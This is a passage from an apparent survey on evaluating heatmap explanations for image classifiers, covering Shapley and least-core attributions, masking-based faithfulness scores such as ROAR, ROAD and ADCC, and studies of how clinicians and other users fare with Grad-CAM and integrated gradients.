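One controlled test used a training set in which every dog picture and 30% of the cat pictures had a red marker, while the bird pictures had none. The explanations were then compared on cat pictures selected because the marker helped when there was little context and hurt when there was a lot. On a ResNet-50, Shapley values gave the marked patches an average of 0.22, and the least core gave them 0.04.

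They also found 354 natural distractors for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On average, Shapley values gave these regions 2.34 and the least core gave them 1.26. In one picture of a stove, adding the fire lowered the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80 when much of the rest of the picture was visible, yet Shapley values gave the fire 3.60 and the least core gave it 0.85.

These results support the theory, but the researchers selected regions with the sign reversal that the theory concerns. On other regions that affected the prediction, the least core gave slightly more credit than Shapley values did. Giving the distractors less credit is not necessarily more faithful, since they do help in some contexts. The least core can also fail to show harm. In the invented example, the marker lowers the complete picture's score by 3 but receives 0 credit. Removing the marker, the rule of thumb behind Ablation-CAM,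 gives −3 and needs only two evaluations.

Another of their tests measured ε, a measure of stability, for several methods on 100 ImageNet pictures, after rescaling the Grad-CAM maps to add up to the full score. The least core, which minimizes ε by design, averaged 0.58. Shapley values averaged 0.69 and Grad-CAM 0.70, so the Shapley axioms gave almost no advantage in stability over Grad-CAM's heuristic.

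The impossibility theorem also covers the Owen value and the least core. When a model adds up separate feature effects, both methods attribute to each feature its own effect, as the Shapley value does. Both are also complete, so they meet the theorem's definition of a complete and linear method.

### Axioms as a statement of assumptions

Sarpong and Commey defend axioms on the more modest grounds that they make a method's assumptions explicit. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such a disagreement is hard to resolve unless the assumptions are stated, so that a researcher can ask whether the methods used different baselines or treated absent features differently.

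They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices along with the heatmap. In the bear example, a reader who knows the baseline was black can see why the bear received no credit.

This is a good reason to prefer a derived method when its assumptions fit the question, but the axioms only specify how the method behaves and don't guarantee that its explanation is faithful. The impossibility theorem limits what users can infer from the scores of integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey also wrongly describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

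### Exact values and provable bounds

Even after the game is fixed, computing its Shapley values exactly can be infeasible. For neural networks the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most programs therefore estimate the values by sampling, as Jung and Oh did.

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds instead. For each feature, their algorithm works as follows:

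1. Put all groups of the other features into one branch.
2. Use methods from neural network verification to bound how much the feature can change the output in that branch.
3. Split a branch in two, according to whether the groups contain some other feature, and bound each part separately.
4. Add up the bounds, weighting each branch by its share of the Shapley average, and repeat until the total bounds are close enough.

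In the invented head from the earlier sections, channel 1 adds 2 to the logit when channel 2 is absent and 4 when it is present. If the bounds are tight, the first branch gives a range of 2 to 4 for channel 1's Shapley value. Splitting on channel 2 gives two branches with weight 1/2 each, so the value is exactly (2 + 4)/2 = 3.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually reaches the exact value. With suitable bounds, it needs one step for a linear model, and it can stop early on a ReLU network if the feature's effect becomes linear within each branch. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of features. In their tests on tabular and image data, the algorithm handled search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could.

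The bounds give researchers a reliable reference for checking sampled Shapley values, including on networks too large for earlier exact methods. But they apply only to the chosen game, so an exact calculation would confirm both an attribution of 0 to the bear with a black baseline and an attribution of 4 with a white one.

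## Whether masking scores can decide between methods

Axioms cannot determine which heatmap is faithful, so most claims that one coefficient rule is better than another rely on masking scores. Poppi and colleagues tested these scores on a map that explains nothing.

### A map of ones

Their map, Fake-CAM, has the value 1 at every pixel except the one in the top left corner, where it is 0. It is the same for every picture, class and network. Multiplying a picture by it blackens a single pixel, so the confidence hardly changes. Poppi and colleagues compared it with real methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. These are some of the results for VGG-16, in percent:

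| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average brightness | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 35.70 | 32.87 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 19.56 | 11.12 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 4.09 | 14.95 | 11.59 | 13.68 | 46.29 |
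| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 36.60 | 8.82 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 47.00 | 9.52 | 20.27 | 81.66 |

Fake-CAM had the best average drop on all six networks in the study, and the best increase in confidence on four. Neither score penalizes a map for highlighting too much. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied, so insertion and deletion take them in an arbitrary order. Deletion clearly shows that the map is poor, but Fake-CAM's insertion score is 16 points better than Grad-CAM's.

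The last column is the remedy that Poppi and colleagues propose, a combined score called ADCC:

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) )

Complexity is the map's average brightness. Coherency is the correlation, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the picture's heatmap and a second heatmap made from the picture multiplied by the first. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero whenever one of its terms is. Fake-CAM is perfectly coherent and causes almost no drop, but its complexity is 100%, so the term 1 − complexity is close to zero and so is its ADCC.

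ADCC therefore prevents a method from scoring well just by producing bright maps, but it also depends on a judgement about how much size should count. On ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet, Score-CAM had an average drop of 7.2% and Grad-CAM 28.1%, yet Grad-CAM had a slightly higher ADCC (76.1 against 75.4) because its maps were much darker. Giving a little more weight to the drop would reverse the order.

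Another trivial map scores well on ADCC. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes "HalfCAM", which sets every pixel to 0.5 except one at 0 and one at 1. This dims the whole picture but often leaves the object recognisable. If the confidence falls by 10%, the ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11), or 73%, about the same as for Grad-CAM++ in the table. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real methods.

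Domeniconi and colleagues replace the average drop in the formula with a score called ROAD, described below, and name the result ARCC. They tested it by pasting coloured shapes onto busy backgrounds unrelated to the class, so that the shape was the right answer for a map to highlight. Of the scores they compared, ARCC correlated most with the right answer and average drop least. Some of ARCC's lead may come from the test, because the pictures included very small shapes and ARCC gives small maps higher scores. On the artificial birds of Hesse and colleagues, ARCC did about as well as ROAD alone.

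### The same network, a different ranking

Jung and Oh also tested these rules with VGG-16 on ImageNet, using 1,000 random images. The two sets of results look like this:

| Method | Average drop, 50,000 images | Average drop, 1,000 images | Insertion, 50,000 images | Insertion, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42% | 31.89% | 0.196 | 0.443 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84% | 31.36% | 0.150 | 0.446 |
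| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88% | 30.53% | 0.366 | 0.435 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13% | 29.91% | 0.470 | 0.435 |

XGrad-CAM, the rule derived from axioms, is 7 points worse than Grad-CAM in the larger study and half a point better in the smaller one. Average drop and insertion rank the four rules in the same order in the larger study, but in nearly opposite orders in the smaller one, with a rank correlation of −0.8.

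Chance explains little of this. The drop for each image lies between 0 and 100%, so the standard error of a mean over 1,000 images is at most 1.6 points. That might cover XGrad-CAM's half-point lead, but Grad-CAM's own average drop is twice as large in one study as in the other. (Chattopadhyay and colleagues had got 46.6% for the same rule and type of network.)

The protocols must differ somewhere, most likely in the layer used. Both studies aimed for the last convolutional layer, but in VGG-16 a ReLU and a max-pooling step come right after it, so the phrase can refer to different grids. In Cai's benchmark, moving back to the last convolution more than doubled the average drop of some methods. Such a difference would fit the figures of Poppi and colleagues, where Grad-CAM did worse on insertion than Fake-CAM's arbitrary order, but 10 points better than Fake-CAM on ResNet-50.

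*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, lists other candidates: the size of the altered patches, the replacement for the removed pixels, and the choice between the confidence in the predicted class and in the true one. This last choice matters whenever the network is wrong, as a VGG network is on nearly a third of ImageNet images. The replacement can differ without anyone noticing, because multiplying a pixel by zero makes it black if the program does this before standardising the colours, but gives it the average colour if it does so afterwards.

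Jung and Oh themselves note that average drop and increase in confidence tend to favour maps of large magnitude. In the larger study, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM produced the dimmest maps and had the worst average drops. But brightness does not fully explain the scores, since Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ with darker maps.

### Why a masked picture misleads the network

Machine learning normally assumes that test pictures resemble the training pictures, but a photograph with most of its pixels missing does not. The network's confidence may therefore fall because the evidence is gone or because the picture is unlike anything the network was trained on.

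Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of each ImageNet picture with the average colour cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network of the same design trained on such pictures reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

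Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall counts as better.

The study repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random. Two methods that combine 15 noisy copies of a map, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did far better than random. The study included no methods that weight activation maps.

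ROAR's obvious weakness, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. But their own artificial example shows that the original and retrained models can depend on different features. It has 16 features, which all carry the same noise in different strengths, and 4 of them also carry a signal. When they removed the 12 noise-only features first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until those 12 were gone. They consider this a success for ROAR because it shows that the 12 features were worthless.

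But the original model did use the noise-only features. The least-squares fit gives them weights that help cancel the noise in the other four, so removing them harmed the model. ROAR tested whether the data were sufficient without these features, but a heatmap is supposed to describe the model.

### Leaking masks and better filling

Retraining also lets the new network learn from where pixels were removed. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole on the same side, and the network can learn to answer from the hole's position. Its accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap gets a bad score.

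In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues found the leak in practice on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. A network that saw only the black-and-white masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures.

They therefore fill each hole so that it is hard to see. A removed pixel gets a weighted mean of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct ones and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, plus a little noise. Where neighbours are missing as well, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. The table shows how far different versions of the test then agree in ranking eight methods, as a rank correlation:

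| Versions compared | Average colour | Filling from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, reversing the order of removal produced an unrelated ranking of the methods. Better filling brought the two rankings much closer, though with a correlation of 0.6 they could still differ substantially. Rong and colleagues partly defend this disagreement, because one method may be good at finding the important pixels and another at finding the irrelevant ones. Better filling also meant that retraining made almost no difference, so they drop it and call the result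 ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. All eight methods they tested were versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so the study did not test channel coefficients.

ROAR and ROAD are also both biased towards smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels of bird photographs in two ways that use no information about any network. The retrained accuracy was 71% after removing scattered random pixels and 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area, which is a much better score under ROAR.

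Blurring a real heatmap cannot add information about the network, but in 81 comparisons it improved the ROAR result 76 times and the ROAD result 78 times. Some of this gain may be genuine, since blurring a noisy map can make it more accurate, just as averaging noisy measurements does, but the gain from the random rectangle cannot be explained this way.

Grad-CAM was the exception, with mixed results, because its maps are already smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own pixel-level method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. ROAR is therefore a poor way to compare Grad-CAM with a method that scores pixels. It should be fairer for comparing two coefficient rules, because their maps come from the same coarse grid.

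### Fine-tuning on random masks

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) try to keep the benefit of retraining without letting the masks reveal the class. They fine-tune one copy of the network on pictures with random parts missing, and use that copy to test every method. Since no heatmap influences the training masks, the copy cannot learn to read the class from their shape. During the test they remove only a random part of the highlighted area, and never more of the picture than the copy was trained to handle.

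To see whether a score gets rankings right, they added increasing amounts of noise to a heatmap, which gives six versions with a known order from best to worst. With Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet, the rank correlation with that order was as follows, where 1 is perfect and −1 is exactly backwards. (The signs are the reverse of the published ones.)

| Score, removing highlighted pixels | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
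|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Partial random removal, no fine-tuning | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked almost pure noise above Grad-CAM. F-Fidelity was the only score that put the maps in roughly the right order on both collections, though it was far from perfect on the first. Removing the unhighlighted pixels instead led all four scores to the right order, so keeping what a map highlights seems to be a safer test than deleting it.

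However, the test only requires telling a map from a copy with a fifth of it replaced by noise, which is much easier than telling Grad-CAM from XGrad-CAM. The comparison also left out ROAD, and fine-tuning still changes the network, though less than retraining does.

Other researchers have changed what replaces the removed pixels or what is measured. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes replacing a region with the same region from a paired source image, which keeps the result realistic but requires such a pair. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) fixes how often the prediction must survive, for example in 90% of cases, and uses calibration pictures to find the threshold that achieves this. It then compares how much of the picture each method needs. A map of random scores may need nearly all of it, so this comparison detects Fake-CAM's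 trick. But the removed pixels are set to a fixed value, which brings back the problem of strange pictures.

### How often the scores agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their checks from psychological testing, where an unreliable test cannot be a valid one. They treated each picture as an examiner who ranks the heatmap methods, and computed how far the examiners agree:

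α = 1 − ( observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance )

The consistency of a removal score's ranking of methods across pictures can be measured on a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every picture and 0 means random rankings. In tests of several removal scores on a small network for CIFAR-10, the rankings could be unreliable from picture to picture. A method with a better average score can therefore still give the worse map for a particular picture. The results also depended on whether removed pixels were replaced with the average colour or random colours, and the scores did not all measure the same thing.

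*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising this agreement by changing how the classifier is trained. This may help in building a benchmark, but it does not help with a classifier already in use.

Recent studies find mixed agreement among faithfulness scores. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, reports strong correlations among five scores and moderate ones, around 0.5 to 0.65, with a sixth. Infidelity and one other score were unrelated to the rest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a new score and finds rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.43 with two established ones when the dataset and model stay the same. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, because scores that remove features in the same way can share the same bias.

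### When a difference means something

The best defence of masking scores is that they test the model by intervening on it. If a network stays confident when given only the highlighted region, that region is sufficient for its prediction, whatever a person would have expected. According to Zhang and McMillan, a high insertion score shows that the retained pixels are sufficient along one particular path of altered images, which depends on the filling, the masking method and the step size. This is a fact about the model, and it is what someone looking for a sufficient region needs to know.

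A masking score differs from a region's share of the original score. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at the layer before pooling reproduces CAM, whose cells are exact shares of the logit. Yet Poppi and colleagues found Grad-CAM the worst of the four real methods on that network by average drop, increase in confidence, insertion and deletion. These results show that an exact account of the logit can make a poor mask, but they do not refute the algebra behind CAM.

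A difference between two coefficient rules counts as evidence only if both rules are tested with the same images, network, layer, class and filling, and the difference is larger than its variation across images. It should also hold with a second kind of filling and with the reverse order of removal. The better rule should still do better when the maps have equal brightness, and it should beat controls such as HalfCAM and random rectangles. *NObSP* (2026) removes whole regions when it tests class activation maps, because removing single pixels does not suit such coarse maps.

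Some papers now address part of the problem by using several scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD and localisation alongside insertion and deletion, because the shape of the removed area can leak information. Sarpong and Commey ask papers to report several different scores and any disagreements between them. None of this helps if a method was fitted to the score in question, as in *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains on insertion and deletion and then reports both.

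The large gap between Grad-CAM and random coefficients in Cai's benchmark is probably real, but the gap between XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM on VGG-16 is no evidence for either rule.

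## Whether derived coefficients help the people who use heatmaps

Masking scores test a heatmap on the network without testing whether it helps the people who read it. Most experiments with people compare having a heatmap with having none. The few that compare a heuristic method with a derived one usually use Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, which differ in resolution as well as in where their weights come from.

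### Predicting a model's next answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison in the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant worked on one task with one kind of map, over three rounds. In each round they studied five pictures with the maps and the classifier's answers, then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures shown without maps. Hiding the maps in the test prevents a method from scoring well just because its maps give away the answer.

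One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that untrained people cannot tell apart by shape. The third was a standard ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives people's accuracy relative to that of people who saw no maps, so 1.34 means about a third more correct predictions. Each figure comes from roughly 30 people.

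| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Covering patches | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |

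On huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps got 84% of the last round right, compared with 73% for integrated gradients and 63% without maps. The gain from integrated gradients was not statistically significant. On the leaves, the gain from integrated gradients was significant and the gain from Grad-CAM was not, though their scores were practically the same (1.11 and 1.10). No map helped with the foxes.

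This is the most direct evidence available, and it shows no general advantage for the derived method. It is also weak evidence for heuristic coefficients, because the husky classifier was a GoogLeNet, and on its pooled head Grad-CAM normally gives the same map as CAM. A smooth patch over the snow may be easier to read than scattered pixels, whereas the veins and edges of a leaf need finer detail.

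Colin and colleagues also found that maps with better deletion scores were not more useful to people, and the relationship was if anything slightly negative. They suspect that the fox result reflects a general limit of heatmaps. A map can show that the ears mattered, but not whether it was their shape or their width. In the fox task, the regions highlighted for the two classes looked very similar, and no choice of coefficients would change that.

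### Finding a cue that nobody mentioned

People often want a heatmap to reveal a shortcut they don't yet know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps can do this by training classifiers to rely on a planted cue, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible planted cues, but not the other.

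The only heatmap that participants saw was SmoothGrad. Others saw the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction, or a measure of how much the classifier responds to a named concept such as stripes. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
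|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmap was ineffective, because only people who had both the warning and the named concepts rejected the faulty model. I think this is slightly harsh, because people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, with or without a warning, while people who saw no explanation did not. But their median rating of the faulty model was 3, which means they were undecided, and nobody should deploy a safety check that leaves its users undecided about a broken model.

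The experiment included no heatmap derived from axioms, so it doesn't show whether one would have helped. A separate measurement without users included integrated gradients. The researchers ran both kinds of classifier on pictures with the tag and scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

| Pictures | Plain gradient, faulty model | Plain gradient, sound model | Integrated gradients, faulty model | Integrated gradients, sound model |
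|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

A useful method would score high with the faulty model and low with the sound one. Integrated gradients were clearly better at this than the plain gradient only on the hand X-rays. On the dogs, they marked the tag almost as strongly when the classifier did not rely on it as when it did, which would be a false alarm. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background. The measurement did not include class activation maps.

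Adebayo and colleagues recommend heatmaps for confirming a suspicion about a visible cue. The user should pick pictures that contain the cue and make the map for the class it is linked to. Colin and colleagues' husky task suggests that people can sometimes discover a cue by themselves, but the cue was the background of every picture, and half of the examples showed the classifier making a mistake. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic that some explanations can reveal unknown cues. Its proposed score works for any type of explanation, but no users took part, so the score measures whether an explanation contains the information, not whether anyone would notice it.

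### Agreement with radiologists' outlines

In medical imaging, researchers have compared heuristic and derived maps directly, but mostly against outlines drawn by experts. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and patch covering alongside integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. Three others drew their own outlines, which showed how closely experts agree.

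Grad-CAM generally located the findings best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists. Its brightest point also fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point they picked. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines more than the radiologists did.

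These results are probably weak evidence about Grad-CAM's coefficients. Grad-CAM did best with a DenseNet-121, which normally has the pooled head on which Grad-CAM, CAM and HiResCAM agree. The network scored 0.969 at recognising tubes, wires and other devices, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet the map's brightest point was on the device in only 36% of cases. A coarse grid traces thin tubes poorly, and the network may also have used other signs that a patient had one. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model or the map is at fault.

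Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran a wider set of tests on eight methods. They used 10,675 chest X-rays for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and 14,863 for pneumonia, and held back about a tenth of each set for testing. To measure localisation, they treated the brightness of each pixel in the saliency map as a guess about whether it lay inside the outline, and scored the guesses, with 1 being perfect.

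On collapsed lungs the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, and on pneumonia between 0.160 and 0.519. Networks trained on the outlines reached 0.404 and 0.596. The average of all the training outlines, which is the same for every patient, scored 0.142 and 0.465. Only XRAI, which groups the scores from integrated gradients into regions, beat this average on both collections.

The table shows the collections on which each of three methods passed each test. To pass either of the two stability tests, a method needed a structural similarity above 0.5.

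| Test | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locates findings better than the average outline | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Changes enough when the weights are random | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Stays similar after retraining the same network | Pneumonia | Neither | Both |
| Stays similar with a different network | Pneumonia | Neither | Pneumonia |

Integrated gradients failed every test, while XRAI, which is built on it, located the findings best. Both rest on the same axioms, so the better localisation must come from XRAI's grouping of pixels into regions. XRAI failed the test on random weights, which suggests that a map can fit the outlines well and still reveal little about what the network learned.

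Comparing a map with an outline measures only localisation, so a faithful map can score badly, as with the train and its tracks. Arun and colleagues give a medical example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to rely on the tube. A faithful map would then highlight the tube, much of which can lie outside the outline of the collapsed lung. For anyone who just wants to find the disease, Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend a network trained to locate it, but such a network does not explain the classifier.

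Newer studies still find that Grad-CAM often misses the lesion. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had made them. Only 37 marked the right slice of the scan, and none marked the core of the lesion. The competing maps did better, but they came from a different network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mapping rule.

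### Clinicians who saw both kinds of map

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM appeared in 20 of them, SHAP in nine and integrated gradients in six. The review's list of 33 methods also includes CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM, but not XGrad-CAM, LIFT-CAM, ShapleyCAM or HiResCAM. The debate over how to derive the coefficients of activation maps has therefore hardly influenced which methods clinicians evaluate, and these studies don't show whether a doctor would do better with one of the derived versions.

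Two studies on prostate scans, with ten radiologists each, come closest to a direct comparison. Both included Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad as well as integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP. In one, the radiologists rated all the methods poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In the other, the maps did not help the radiologists detect lesions. Including derived methods did not prevent either result, though ten readers per study are too few to rule out a modest difference between methods.

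Users' preference for an explanation is no better a guide to whether it helps them. In another study in the review, clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, though the alternative was a decision tree rather than a heuristic heatmap. They also agreed with the model in 86% of cases, even when the researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions.

### Studies that compare a map with no map

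Most of the remaining studies test whether an explanation helps at all, so they cannot show which coefficient rule works better. Ud Din and colleagues report a positive effect on decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but they rate only eight of all 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and some of those eight had discouraging results. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the maps, 31% were wrong.

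In an earlier study of diabetic eye disease, which Arun and colleagues cite, integrated gradients maps also did not improve doctors' readings beyond what the prediction alone achieved. A heuristic map and a derived one both added little to the prediction, though the studies involved different specialties and different readers.

Results from real clinics are mixed. When 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during routine work, they did not change their diagnoses. A three-centre study in the same review reported a significant improvement.

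Some recent trials report much better results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, from early 2026, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, and they read about 25% faster. But they always read the 912 images without the maps first, and a second look at the same scan would probably be quicker and more accurate anyway.

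*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) gives better evidence that an explanation can help, because it compares predictions alone with predictions plus explanations. With explanations added, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The explanations imitated a dermatologist's reasoning, so the result does not carry over to ordinary heatmaps.

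A random map would be a useful control in such trials, since any coloured overlay may make a reader look more carefully. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) included ten random maps and ten made from the true outlines when it compared Grad-CAM with maps built from a transformer's attention. The colours can also matter. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a test of CAM on spinal X-rays in which 16 specialists diagnosed more accurately with the traditional colour scheme.

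Users can also reject heatmaps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, seven radiologists complained that highlights were broad and generic or in the wrong place. Five fully distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it.

### What the 2026 advice for pathologists rests on

Innani and colleagues recommend different methods for different questions about microscope slides, rather than naming a single best one. They recommend Grad-CAM only for showing where a model focused. They suggest integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation for measuring how much each feature contributed, and ask researchers to report the baseline or the propagation rule. They also advise researchers to test whether altering a region changes the output before claiming that it drove the prediction, preferably by blurring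 the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue.

This advice is sensible given what the methods compute, but it is not based on evidence that pathologists make better decisions with integrated gradients than with Grad-CAM. Innani and colleagues themselves call for studies of how pathologists use explanations in their daily work. They also doubt that a heatmap is enough, because pathologists think in terms of glands, dividing cells and immune infiltration, and a bright region does not show which of these the model responded to.
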